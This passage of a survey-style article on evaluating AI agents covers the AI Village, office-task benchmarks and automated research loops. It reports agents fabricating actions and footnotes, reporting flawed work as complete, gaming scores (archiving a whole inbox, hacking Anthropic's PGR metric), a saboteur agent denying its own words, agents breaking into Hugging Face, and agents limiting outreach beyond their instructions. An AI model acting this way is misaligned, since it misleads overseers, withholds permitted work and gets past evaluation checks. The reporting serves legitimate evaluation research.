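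The team looked for deliberate deception in 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning. It found 64 cases, or about one per 1,700 summaries, in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so, for example by reporting an action it had never taken. This count leaves out the many false statements that agents made without expressing such an intention.

The agents' incompetence limited the harm, since most of the e-mails could not be delivered. Around the end of the year, the agents chose to perform "acts of kindness" by sending thank-you messages, which some recipients considered spam. The team then told the agents not to contact strangers unprompted, and later introduced the approval tool. An agent now has to submit the recipient and text of a message, and the team approves it only if it should be of substantial value to the recipient.

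### Later models, and new faults

Tekofsky found the late-2025 models much better at staying on task. Unlike o3, GPT-5.2 did not invent resources or leave its tasks to work on spreadsheets. Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks that would have made Gemini 2.5 Pro give up. Tekofsky had little time to observe GPT-5.2, however, because it joined only in the last weeks of the year.

The fairest comparison comes from two goals that Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both pursued over the same period, with the same general scaffold. In a chess tournament, Opus played 15 games and Sonnet played 8. For an online museum, Opus built 18 exhibits and Sonnet built 8. A change of audience can't explain the difference, since the models worked at the same time. But the counts measure pace, not quality, and Sonnet had a memory file going back to April.

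Later models also failed in new ways. Gemini 3 Pro reached an empty inbox by archiving every e-mail, a simple case of reward hacking, or satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended task. In the chess tournament, the only checkmates came from agents that let the chess program Stockfish choose their moves. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote in its reasoning that it was in a "simulation". Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a concern in any evaluation, but here the belief was partly wrong because the agents' e-mails reached real people. An agent that thinks those people are simulated has less reason to be careful.

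The 2026 goals tested how agents deal with each other. In one, they built a game together while randomly chosen saboteurs tried to sneak in references to eggs. DeepSeek-V3.2 decided that the untidy spacing in GPT-5's code was a secret message made of the letters E and G, and the group voted GPT-5 out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Another agent showed the logs, but the denial still led others to doubt what they had seen. More honest models would help prevent such denials, but the suspicion of GPT-5 arose merely because deception was possible.

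By the summer, some agents had gone from contacting too many people to contacting too few. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* reports that GPT-5.6 agents limited their outreach more than their instructions required. One filled its memory with rules about not bothering anyone, even though its goal was to reach other AI agents. The team had also tightened its rules since the previous year, so the change may not come entirely from the models.

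### What only a long run can show

A two-week project can expose an agent's false belief, but it can't show whether the agent will still hold it a year later. Gemini 2.5 Pro believed, on and off from 2025 into the summer of 2026, that something was wrong with its computer. By then the agent had run for more than 1,427 hours, as *Saving Gemini* recounts, and had written a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" with supposed proof of an intelligent adversary in the system. On June 22 the team asked the other agents to help. They persuaded it to run some basic network tests, the results contradicted its theory, and it withdrew the theory the same afternoon, according to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026).

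The memory system may explain how such beliefs grow. Gemini 3.1 noticed that agents on a social network were repeating themselves and sensibly made a note to avoid those threads. When it later shortened its memory, the note became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation". Tekofsky discovered the harmless origin only by looking up the older version. Kozobarich thinks this happens more generally, with each summary keeping the conclusions but often dropping the doubts and reasons that went with them.

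Keeping more records has not fixed this. The agents write guides for newcomers but do not point newcomers to them, and they rediscover lessons they have already written down. Claude Opus 4.6 built a "memory palace" of 44,363 rooms, but many of the memories in it are distorted or missing.

*My pitch for the AI Village* raised the possibility that agents trained by reinforcement learning would become more erratic the longer they ran without any reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro fits that description, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was reliable in the Village for months. The Village had only one long-lived copy of each model, so nobody can tell whether Gemini's trouble comes from the model itself or from unlucky early misclicks that it wrote into its memory.

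The Village team has argued that its observations also help anticipate trouble elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* points out that Village agents had already chosen leaders, left notes for each other and accepted instructions from other agents without good reason. It concedes that hindsight made these parallels easier to pick out. The Village agents' behavior also gave no warning of the most serious part of the incident. Most of the OpenAI agents involved had impossible tasks, but Village agents with hopeless goals, such as ending poverty, never resorted to desperate measures. The team suspects this is because nothing rewards them for succeeding.

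### Why there is no clean trend

The goals usually change every week, and repeating a goal doesn't recreate the earlier conditions. A second AI-run fundraiser, for example, wouldn't have the novelty of the first. The team also keeps improving the scaffold and changing the rules, usually because something went wrong. Developers can also affect which models take part. Claude Fable 5 helped prepare the June event but couldn't take part because Anthropic had suspended access to the model after a US export-control order.

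The agents also affect each other's results, so a model's record in the Village depends partly on which other agents were present. Weaker agents distracted stronger ones, as o3 did with its contact list, but in a gaming competition some agents scored higher by copying others' choice of game. In a few trials, a single agent working alone was typically about as effective as the whole Village.

Running several fresh copies of an old and a new model separately on the same goal in the same week would distinguish many of these causes. The copies would lack the long memories and group interaction that make the Village worth watching, so this would have to be an additional experiment. AI Digest has opened more than a year of transcripts to researchers. Binksmith suggests that researchers use them to find out, for example, which agents most often overstate their success, a question that doesn't depend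 on how many people were watching or donating.

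## Office work: one person's tasks and larger samples of paid work

Agents also failed to handle menus and buttons when Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried them on his own office's work in February 2026. He describes the trial in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), which starts from the common complaint that benchmark tasks are too tidy. Soon after OpenAI released GDPval, its collection of office tasks, models had caught up with human experts on it, yet the economy had barely changed. Ho proposed that people instead try agents on their own regular work and repeat the test as models improve.

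He chose three pieces of work that he or his colleagues had already done. He expected them to be fairly hard for AI, and together they required long planning, creativity and taste. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each because he wanted the trial to reflect how he normally uses AI. He counted a task as done only if he would use the result himself.

### Three tasks at Epoch AI

Ho asked Claude Code to rebuild the web page for Epoch AI's GATE model, an economic simulation of AI automation with more than forty parameters. He supplied the paper, the original page and a description of the graphs. Claude Code soon produced a working page, but many of its predictions were far from the official ones. It showed world economic growth starting at 5–6% a year, falling to 3% as automation increased, and recovering near full automation. The page also lacked a mode for comparing different settings, and Ho judged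 it unusable.

Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article on how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025, a subject he had already published an article on. He gave it the survey questions, the results and several earlier articles as style guides. The first draft had no graphs, left out some of the questions and gave unsupported explanations. Ho then sent about forty comments in two rounds, as his colleagues do for him. Claude added graphs and links, but it had trouble placing text on the graphs, and many inaccuracies remained. Ho decided he would rather start again than fix the draft. Kapoor and colleagues list the human role in this trial as "setup-only", which leaves out Ho's comments.

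The third task, which went worst, was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and to Substack, a newsletter platform. The work is tedious and takes Ho about two hours. Claude, working through a Chrome extension, clicked on "File" and reported that no window had opened, although Ho could see one. It could not select the whole text, so it copied one block at a time. After a restart, it began reading the document screenshot by screenshot, and Ho gave up.

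He switched to ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, which copied the main text on its second try. It then put the cursor in the wrong place and did not use Substack's footnote feature. It left out some footnotes and made up the others. At one point the cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. Ho does not report any attempt at the website half of the job.

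He gave AI a 10% chance of completing the web page task by the end of 2026, 5% for the article and 10% for the transfer. He didn't expect the chance for the transfer to reach 50% until mid-2028.

### Where the factor of 40 to 100 came from

Ho thought the failed transfer fitted a finding about time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. These horizons were supposedly 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for text-based work. Ho wrote that this could reduce a five-hour horizon to three minutes, which assumes a factor of 100. A factor of 40 would reduce it to seven and a half minutes.

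The figure comes from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which describes the best models as of March 2025. Kapoor and colleagues cite Ho's article for it, but three office tasks could not have produced it. METR used published scores from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer from pictures of its screen, and ran no new tests. It had only each model's overall score, not the scores for individual tasks that would have shown how fast success falls as tasks get longer. It therefore borrowed that rate from software tasks, where each doubling in length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, and calculated the time horizon that would produce the overall score.

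Epoch AI reports that the median OSWorld task took people only about 112 seconds. METR warns that its method can produce large errors for horizons far from a benchmark's typical task length. For example, if every task took two minutes, a score of 86% would imply a horizon of about 16 minutes, using METR's borrowed rate for how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If the true rate were half that, the same score would imply a horizon of more than two hours.

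Vision is also a doubtful explanation for the gap. OSWorld traced 75% of failed examples to inaccurate mouse clicks, but METR found a similar gap on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's code. The figure was reasonable evidence that agents in early 2025 were far worse at operating ordinary programs than at coding, but it is too rough and too old to indicate how long a job they can manage now.

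### Clicking has improved more than finishing

People completed about 72% of the original OSWorld tasks. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% and the best specialised agent 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Dong (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, graded intermediate steps as well as the result and still found misplaced clicks among the typical failures. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this stricter test, against 83.4% on OSWorld.

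The strongest models in December had almost no such trouble with office software. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Agents saw the apps only as screenshots. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%. Terra, Opus 5.5 and three other models lost no points to faulty clicking, typing or saving.

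The remaining errors came mostly from misreading the screen, and agents seldom noticed them. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. This may be worse for an employer than Claude's struggle with the File menu, which was obvious to Ho, because a wrong number in a finished spreadsheet is easy to overlook.

The best models can now reliably do the kind of clicking and selecting that stopped Ho's agents, although this test did not include Google Docs or Substack. His estimate of even odds by mid-2028 therefore looks too late. The CRUX agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, had already got through Apple's forms in early 2026, so his results never reflected a general limit on browser work.

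Agents still find long jobs hard. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim through an outdated website. It has to follow a tutorial, match receipts with bank records, find the employee's details in an old report, notice an e-mail that arrives midway, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints. An agent must pass all of them to complete a task fully, but the partial score gives credit for each one passed.

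The results below for the first two models come from XLANG Lab's paper, and the rest come from the tracker Steel.dev as of late November 2026.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Who ran it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | XLANG Lab |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI, a partner in the benchmark |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, its developer |
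| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | OpenAI, on the tasks that need no internet |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |

Fable 5.1 leads on both measures, but Anthropic's changes make the size of its lead uncertain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2% on the offline tasks, close behind Astra. The tracker has no results for later models such as Claude Fable 5.2.

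Fable 5.1's two scores imply that it earned about 62% of the available credit on the tasks it did not finish. The value of this partial work depends on what is missing. An expense claim with one wrong account code needs a quick correction, but if the agent never submitted the claim, the employee has not been reimbursed.

XLANG Lab's analysis covers older models, chiefly Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The models operated the programs well enough but forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped final checks. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them. No model in the comparison completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

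Agents in OSWorld 2.0 may write code and edit files directly, so it is not a pure test of visual computer use. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort that way. Artificial Analysis found that on its office tasks, the top models scored slightly higher with code tools than through the screen, at a half to a third of the cost. These tests suggest that basic clicking is no longer the main obstacle in familiar programs. The mid-2026 models had more trouble keeping track of a long job, and even the best later agents fail to finish more than half of the long tasks.

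### Larger samples of paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Its tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Ho counts 1,320 tasks, which take an expert about seven hours each on average. For the first results, experts compared each model's output with a professional's on 220 of the tasks. CoinGeek reported that Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied on 47% and GPT-5 on 38.8%. GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the professionals by the time Ho wrote.

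Many published results now come from GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the testing company Artificial Analysis and graded by a language model. It gives models Elo ratings, which rank them by their results against each other, as in chess. In May 2026, LLM Stats' *GDPval-AA* listed Claude Sonnet 4.6 first with 1,633 points and Opus 4.6 second with 1,606. An employer can't tell from these ratings whether either model's work is good enough to use. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1, but the number of turns measures efficiency, not quality.

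Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* is a harder test, with 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three people compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as at least as good.

At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had succeeded on 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Better models may not account for the whole rise, because the later agents also had larger budgets, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised their drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out.

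The gaps between models are also small. Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by five projects out of 240. The Decoder earlier reported a score of 16.1% for Fable 5, based on the 218 projects that graders could evaluate before the US government restricted access to the model. Anthropic has since released newer Fable models, so the best score possible today is probably higher than 15.8%.

Scores depend heavily on which tasks are sampled. GPT-5.2 matched experts on GDPval but succeeded on only 2.5% of the freelance projects, which tend to be longer and often require 3D models, video or several files that must be consistent with each other. Even the freelance projects exclude work that involves dealing directly with clients. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both collections are so self-contained that high scores would not mean AI could take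 over a whole occupation.

Grading such work is difficult too. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing image-generated picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a grader would discover only by opening the file. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to inspect files and calibrated it on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.25%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so an automated grader may be adequate for comparing models but quite wrong about how much of their work is acceptable. OpenAI found a milder problem with its own GDPval grader, which agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

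The freelance results are also evidence against using time horizons to forecast office work in general, because agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. The agents could not transcribe music, which can be quick for a professional, but they finished in minutes some coding jobs that would take a person hours. Ho used time horizons to forecast the web page task, where they fit better because it was a coding task.

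### What a worker notices and what he may distort

The article would have carried Ho's name, so he cared whether each explanation had any support and how long the repairs would take. Someone who compares two finished files may notice the same errors but doesn't have to fix them. Ho also watched the agents work and saw how close the cursor came to the publish button. A grader who saw only the Substack draft would have found the false footnotes but missed what happened with the cursor.

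Ho's knowledge of the job also made him a demanding judge. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares an AI's performance to that of a new employee or outside contractor with little background, rather than a professional who knows the job. Ho wanted an article to his own taste and acknowledged that Claude lacked information about his preferences. A capable new colleague might also have needed more than two rounds of comments.

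A writer at the newsletter Platformer built an AI imitation of its columnist Casey Newton and gave it access to the newsletter's editing logs. The writer found it a decent editor, but often found ordinary Claude's broader comments on drafts annoying. When the imitation wrote columns itself, it still made about one factual error for every two columns. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that more background can help, and that Ho might have got a better article by supplying old drafts with their corrections.

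Ho's choices may have made the agents look weaker than they were. He picked tasks he expected to be difficult, knew that an AI had written the draft, and had his own published version in mind. He stopped after an hour at most, while the agents working on freelance projects had up to 24 hours for each. He acknowledges that heavier users might get more out of the same tools. These objections apply less to the web page, because anyone could check its figures against the official simulation.

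Ho would like economists, lawyers, mathematicians and others to repeat the exercise with their own work, which would reduce the influence of one person's taste. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on over 6,000 tasks. They found that AI had mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. But they included only text tasks that a language model could plausibly do, which would have excluded the transfer to Substack, the task on which Ho's agents did worst.

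## Research tasks scored by a number

Only Ho could decide whether an article was good enough for him to publish, but for some research problems a computer program can score each attempt, often within minutes. An agent can then work in a loop. It changes some code, runs an experiment, reads the score, and keeps the change only if the score improved.

Since March 2026, several groups have let agents run this loop for days on AI research problems. The agents sometimes beat the results of people who had worked on the same problem, but they also found ways to cheat that nobody had foreseen.

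### A hundred experiments overnight

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, maintains nanochat, a small program for training language models. In March 2026 he published a set-up that lets an agent experiment on a simplified version of it. As Karpathy explains in *autoresearch* (2026), three files matter:

- The first prepares the training text and calculates the score. The agent must leave it alone.
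- The second contains the model and the code that trains it. The agent can change anything here, including the model's design and size, the batch size (how much text the model processes between adjustments) and the optimizer (the rule for making those adjustments).
- The third contains plain-language instructions for the agent, which the user can improve over time.

Each trial trains a model for exactly five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). The score measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen, in bits per byte, and lower is better. Measuring per byte keeps scores comparable even if the agent changes how the model splits text into tokens. The time limit keeps them comparable if the agent changes the model's size, since a bigger model trains on less text in five minutes. A user can expect about 12 trials an hour, or about 100 overnight. The drawback is that the agent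 finds the best model for that GPU and a very short training run.

Karpathy's own result came from a private version that ran for two days. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that it carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied the changes to a larger model, with 24 layers instead of 12, and measured its "time to GPT-2", which is how long eight GPUs need to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of 22 tests. The time fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, according to nanochat's *Leaderboard* file. The file does not name the model that did the research.

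*nanochat* lists improvements that people had made earlier in the year. Lower-precision arithmetic saved about 4%, a larger batch 5% and better training text 27%. The agent's 11%, by comparison, came from about 20 changes combined. An agent using the public version of the set-up could not have replaced the training text, the change that saved the most.

Several of the changes corrected oversights in a program that Karpathy had already tuned carefully. *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* (Schmid, 2026) mentions several poor optimizer settings and a part of the model that lacked regularization, a standard protection against overfitting.

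A change that improves the score in a five-minute trial may not help in a longer one. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, describes a separate session of ten and a half hours in which an agent improved the score by 2.82%. The biggest gain came from halving the batch size, but Karpathy had found in February that larger models train better with larger batches, so his test on the 24-layer model is important. He also repeated that test, because chance affects the outcome. Of seven identical runs before the agent's changes, three fell short of GPT-2's score of 0.2565. Five runs with the changes averaged 0.269 after less training, so the 11% improvement is unlikely to be luck.

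### Where the 19% came from

Kapoor and colleagues' survey table gives the improvement in time to GPT-2 as "11–19%", but only the 11% is a gain in training speed. The 19% probably comes from Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, who adapted the loop to a model that expands search queries. According to Schmid, the agent ran 37 experiments in eight hours, and the resulting model scored 19% higher than Lütke's previous one, which was twice its size.

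Lütke also tried a variant of the loop on Liquid, Shopify's software for web page templates. Willison (2026) reports that around 120 experiments made Liquid 53% faster. So the loop can work outside AI research if tests check that the software still works and a benchmark measures its speed.

Critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a family of older methods that automatically search for better model designs. Kahn explains that those methods usually pick their next attempt by random variation or by imitating evolution, whereas an agent can read papers and form a hypothesis. Karpathy called one of the older methods "totally useless by comparison" but offered no test comparing the two.

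He has some support from Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, who considered both agents and evolutionary search while developing an agent system at Anthropic. When training becomes unstable, an agent can find the cause in the logs, correct the settings and try again. An evolutionary search uses only the bad score and may abandon a good idea. Wen and colleagues base this on development runs and did not validate it at full scale.

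### "Can You Train a Computer?"

Karpathy's agent improved a program that already worked. In March 2026, Papailiopoulos and collaborators gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex a harder problem, which was to train a transformer (the kind of neural network behind language models) to function as a general-purpose computer. The network has to run any program it is given, not just one fixed calculation.

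Both agents failed when they worked alone, and turned in reward-hacked solutions. Claude Code succeeded when people guided the work. Its network could carry out multi-step computations that had not appeared in its training. This is an important test because memorising the training examples isn't enough to pass it, so the network has to have learned something more general.

Kapoor and colleagues do not describe the hacks or the guidance, and they report no guided result for Codex. The value of the comparison depends on what that guidance was. If the people guiding the agent supplied the central idea, the agent mainly carried out someone else's research. If they only noticed the cheating and told the agent to try again, a stricter automatic check might have been enough. The survey also names the two coding tools but not the models they ran on, so the failures don't show the limits of any particular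 model.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Anthropic's experiment, published in April 2026, concerns a problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The problem is that people may one day have to supervise models smarter than themselves. Researchers imitate this by training a strong model on examples that a weak model has labeled, with many mistakes. In the main task, each example was a pair of chat replies, and the label marked the supposedly better one.

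The score is called the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (student's accuracy if trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels. If the student reaches 75% with the teacher's faulty labels, the PGR is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a negative PGR means it is worse.

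In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem. Each had its own sandbox, and all of them shared a forum and a store of code. A remote server returned the PGR for any predictions they submitted. The team gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and made much less progress. Prescribing a fixed workflow also hurt their performance, because they could no longer run a small test of an idea before committing to a full experiment.

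Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

The comparison favours the agents in several ways. They worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would have put in 112. The agents started with the researchers' code and could invent new methods, while the researchers tuned existing ones. The agents could also check their predictions against the test set as often as they liked. The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 therefore doesn't show how much better the agents were than a researcher with the same time and freedom. Still, the agents succeeded with many approaches that the researchers had expected to fail.

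One of the simple approaches, with a PGR of 0.68, trains the student first on the half of the examples the teacher is most confident about, then more gently on all of them. A more elaborate one, with a PGR of 0.93, looks for a signal inside the student that seems to track the truth and gives more weight to examples where this signal agrees with the teacher. It then adjusts the student to give the same verdict when the order of the two replies is swapped. Wen and colleagues could understand the methods, and say this took far less time than inventing them would have.

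### Did the methods work elsewhere?

The team tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding problems, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. The better method had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about twice the human baseline for coding. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher in coding. That method relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

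These results are better evidence than the 0.97 score, because the agents had not spent days optimising against the new test sets. They suggest that the best method applies to learning from a weak teacher more generally, though it was only half as effective in coding.

A trial on a commercial model was less successful. The team used Anthropic's own training system to apply one method to Claude Sonnet 4 and gained half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues give its PGR as only 0.78, so the trial shows little about the best method. The method depends on the model's own preferences between replies, and the team suspects that its way of getting them was too crude. So far there is no evidence that any of the agents' methods improves a commercial model.

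### Agents that post-train other models

After a model has learned from a mass of general text, developers train it to follow instructions or do particular jobs, a stage called post-training. The survey by Kapoor and colleagues lists two post-training projects among the newest open-world evaluations but gives no results for either. In one, Thoughtful Lab let agents post-train other AI systems. The other trained models to forecast golf tournament results.

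The weak-to-strong experiment provides firmer evidence, because its agents also post-trained a model. They took one that had learned only from general text and taught it to judge replies. But they had only one goal, measured by one score. A company that post-trains a chatbot wants it to be helpful, accurate, safe and pleasant to use, and these goals can conflict, so success in the experiment doesn't show that an agent could do this broader job.

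### The race to train a small model

Some of the strongest later results come from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest. In its optimizer track, contestants all train the same small model on the same text and may change only the optimizer and related settings. They try to reach a fixed prediction error in as few training steps as possible.

Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds tools for automated research, entered Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the nanogpt speedrun in the spring of 2026. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports about 10,000 runs in two weeks. Opus got down to 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 to 2,950, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

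People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. They also enforced the rules, restarted agents and steered them away from methods they had become fixated on. Claude kept stopping to ask for direction, against its instructions, and was idle for about 22 hours of the first run. GPT-5.5 rarely stopped, but sometimes spent hours adjusting the same few settings.

One restart also gave Claude an advantage. The relaunched agent read the contest's latest public proposals and found Contra-Muon, another competitor's method, which became part of its record. In a separate phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. Their records therefore came from combining and tuning other people's ideas.

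In a later experiment, Prime Intellect cut off internet access and tested 18 models in 153 runs. The agents started at 3,290 steps and were told only that a better method existed. The human record had fallen to 2,600 steps, although the contest had not yet accepted that entry. The table shows the best run for each of six models, as reported in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*.

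| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Length of run | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 35.9% |
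| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8.1% |

Part of Fable 5's final lead came from extra running time, because Prime Intellect let promising runs continue for longer. After a day, Fable 5 was only 35 steps ahead of Opus 5. The company says these two models lead the others however it equalises the budget.

Fable 5 also did better offline than either agent had done in the spring with access to everyone's proposals. But none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning techniques all resemble published ones, which a model may have learned about in training. GPT-5.5 did far worse than it had in the spring, but it ran for about a day instead of two weeks, so losing internet access may not be the only reason.

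Most of the models came up with similar ideas, but the better ones ran more careful experiments. Weaker models rejected a whole approach after one bad run, or took a crash in their own code as proof that an idea didn't work. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of its own bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline results, retried failed ideas after changing the rest of the recipe, and removed parts that had stopped helping. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that worked, it tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together.

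Other reports range from much weaker results to even stronger ones. Backlist's *NanoGPT-Bench* found that coding agents recovered only 9.3% of human progress on a months-long task and mostly adjusted settings. In June, CLS (2026) announced in *Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system* that a system at Recursive had the best results on both nanochat and the nanoGPT speedrun, without any adaptation to either. Prime Intellect's comparison did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the best possible result may well now be better than Fable 5's.

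### Why a reliable score matters

Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 useful changes, a success rate of about 3%. A person would be unlikely to accept that rate, but an agent can, because each failure takes only five minutes and the score shows which changes worked. Anthropic suggests that running many experiments might make up for a lack of "research taste", a sense of which ideas will work.

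This depends on the score being reliable. Suppose 20 of 700 changes help and the other 680 do nothing. If a useless change has a 5% chance of appearing to help, the agent will keep about 34 useless changes, more than the 20 that help. If the chance is 0.1%, it will probably keep at most one useless change. Prime Intellect's standard for a record was roughly this strict. An agent had to train its model eight times, and the average error had to beat the target by a fixed margin.

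Even a score with no random error can measure the wrong thing. The loop keeps whatever raises the score, including tricks that have nothing to do with the research question. Anthropic's agents found these:

| What the agents did | Why the score rose |
| --- | --- |
| Changed one prediction at a time and resubmitted | The rise or fall in the score revealed the correct answer |
| Trained many copies that differed only by chance, kept the luckiest, and used it to train the next generation | Lucky gains on the test set accumulated |
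| Chose the most common answer to each mathematics problem | It was often correct, so the student did not need the teacher |
| Grouped pieces of code by the model that had written them | Some models' code was correct more often |
| Ran the code against tests of their own | The tests showed directly whether it worked |

The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. When they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified the hacked entries, so they do not account for the 0.97.

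The last trick would be good practice in most programming jobs. It was a hack here only because the experiment was about learning from a weak teacher, and the PGR does not measure how the student gets its answers. An agent may therefore cheat without breaking any explicit rule, because the score leaves out part of what the researchers want.

Preventing agents from hacking the score is difficult. Limiting submissions stopped the hacks only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents kept hacking and budgeted their submissions more carefully. Testing on harder problems, or problems from a different source, would normally expose a shortcut, but some of the shortcuts in mathematics and coding worked on those problems too. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend trying the agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

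Prime Intellect had more success preventing cheating in its later experiment. Models in earlier runs had abused the statistical test, so the company fixed the random starting points for the eight training runs and used a program that the agents could not alter for the final check. A separate language model audited every run hourly and found no cheating in hundreds of reports. But such auditors can make mistakes. In the spring experiment, a monitoring agent based on Claude credited GPT-5.5 with 3,027 steps when it had already got down to about 2,950.

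Karpathy expects agents to be able to improve any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. Commercial training also has requirements that are hard to put into one number. Wen and colleagues point out that a method has to use hardware efficiently and fit the company's existing systems, and their agents' score measured neither.

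## Research papers graded by experts

Researchers have to decide what to measure, choose which ideas to test and recognise when an approach has failed, and no simple program can grade those judgements. For the second CRUX evaluation, published in July 2026 and revised in August, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers and had those papers' authors grade the results, a design they call a shadow evaluation. The agents did nearly all the engineering themselves but made little progress on the questions, and both graders rejected the agents' papers.

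### Why the team distrusted peer review

Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences, where the reviewers do not know who wrote them. In 2025 the company Sakana submitted three to a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Another company, Intology, reported that a major conference on language technology had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, though people had helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

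Kirgis and colleagues think such an acceptance proves little, partly because reviewing is erratic. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a top AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a new round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Papers are also cheap to generate, so a developer can submit many and announce only the one that gets in.

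In a shadow evaluation, an agent gets a research question that its graders have already spent months on. The agent can't look up their findings because they haven't published them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, credit the idea to coauthors at the UK AI Security Institute. The design also imitates one way agents might speed up AI research, where a researcher hands over a whole project and then decides whether the result is useful.

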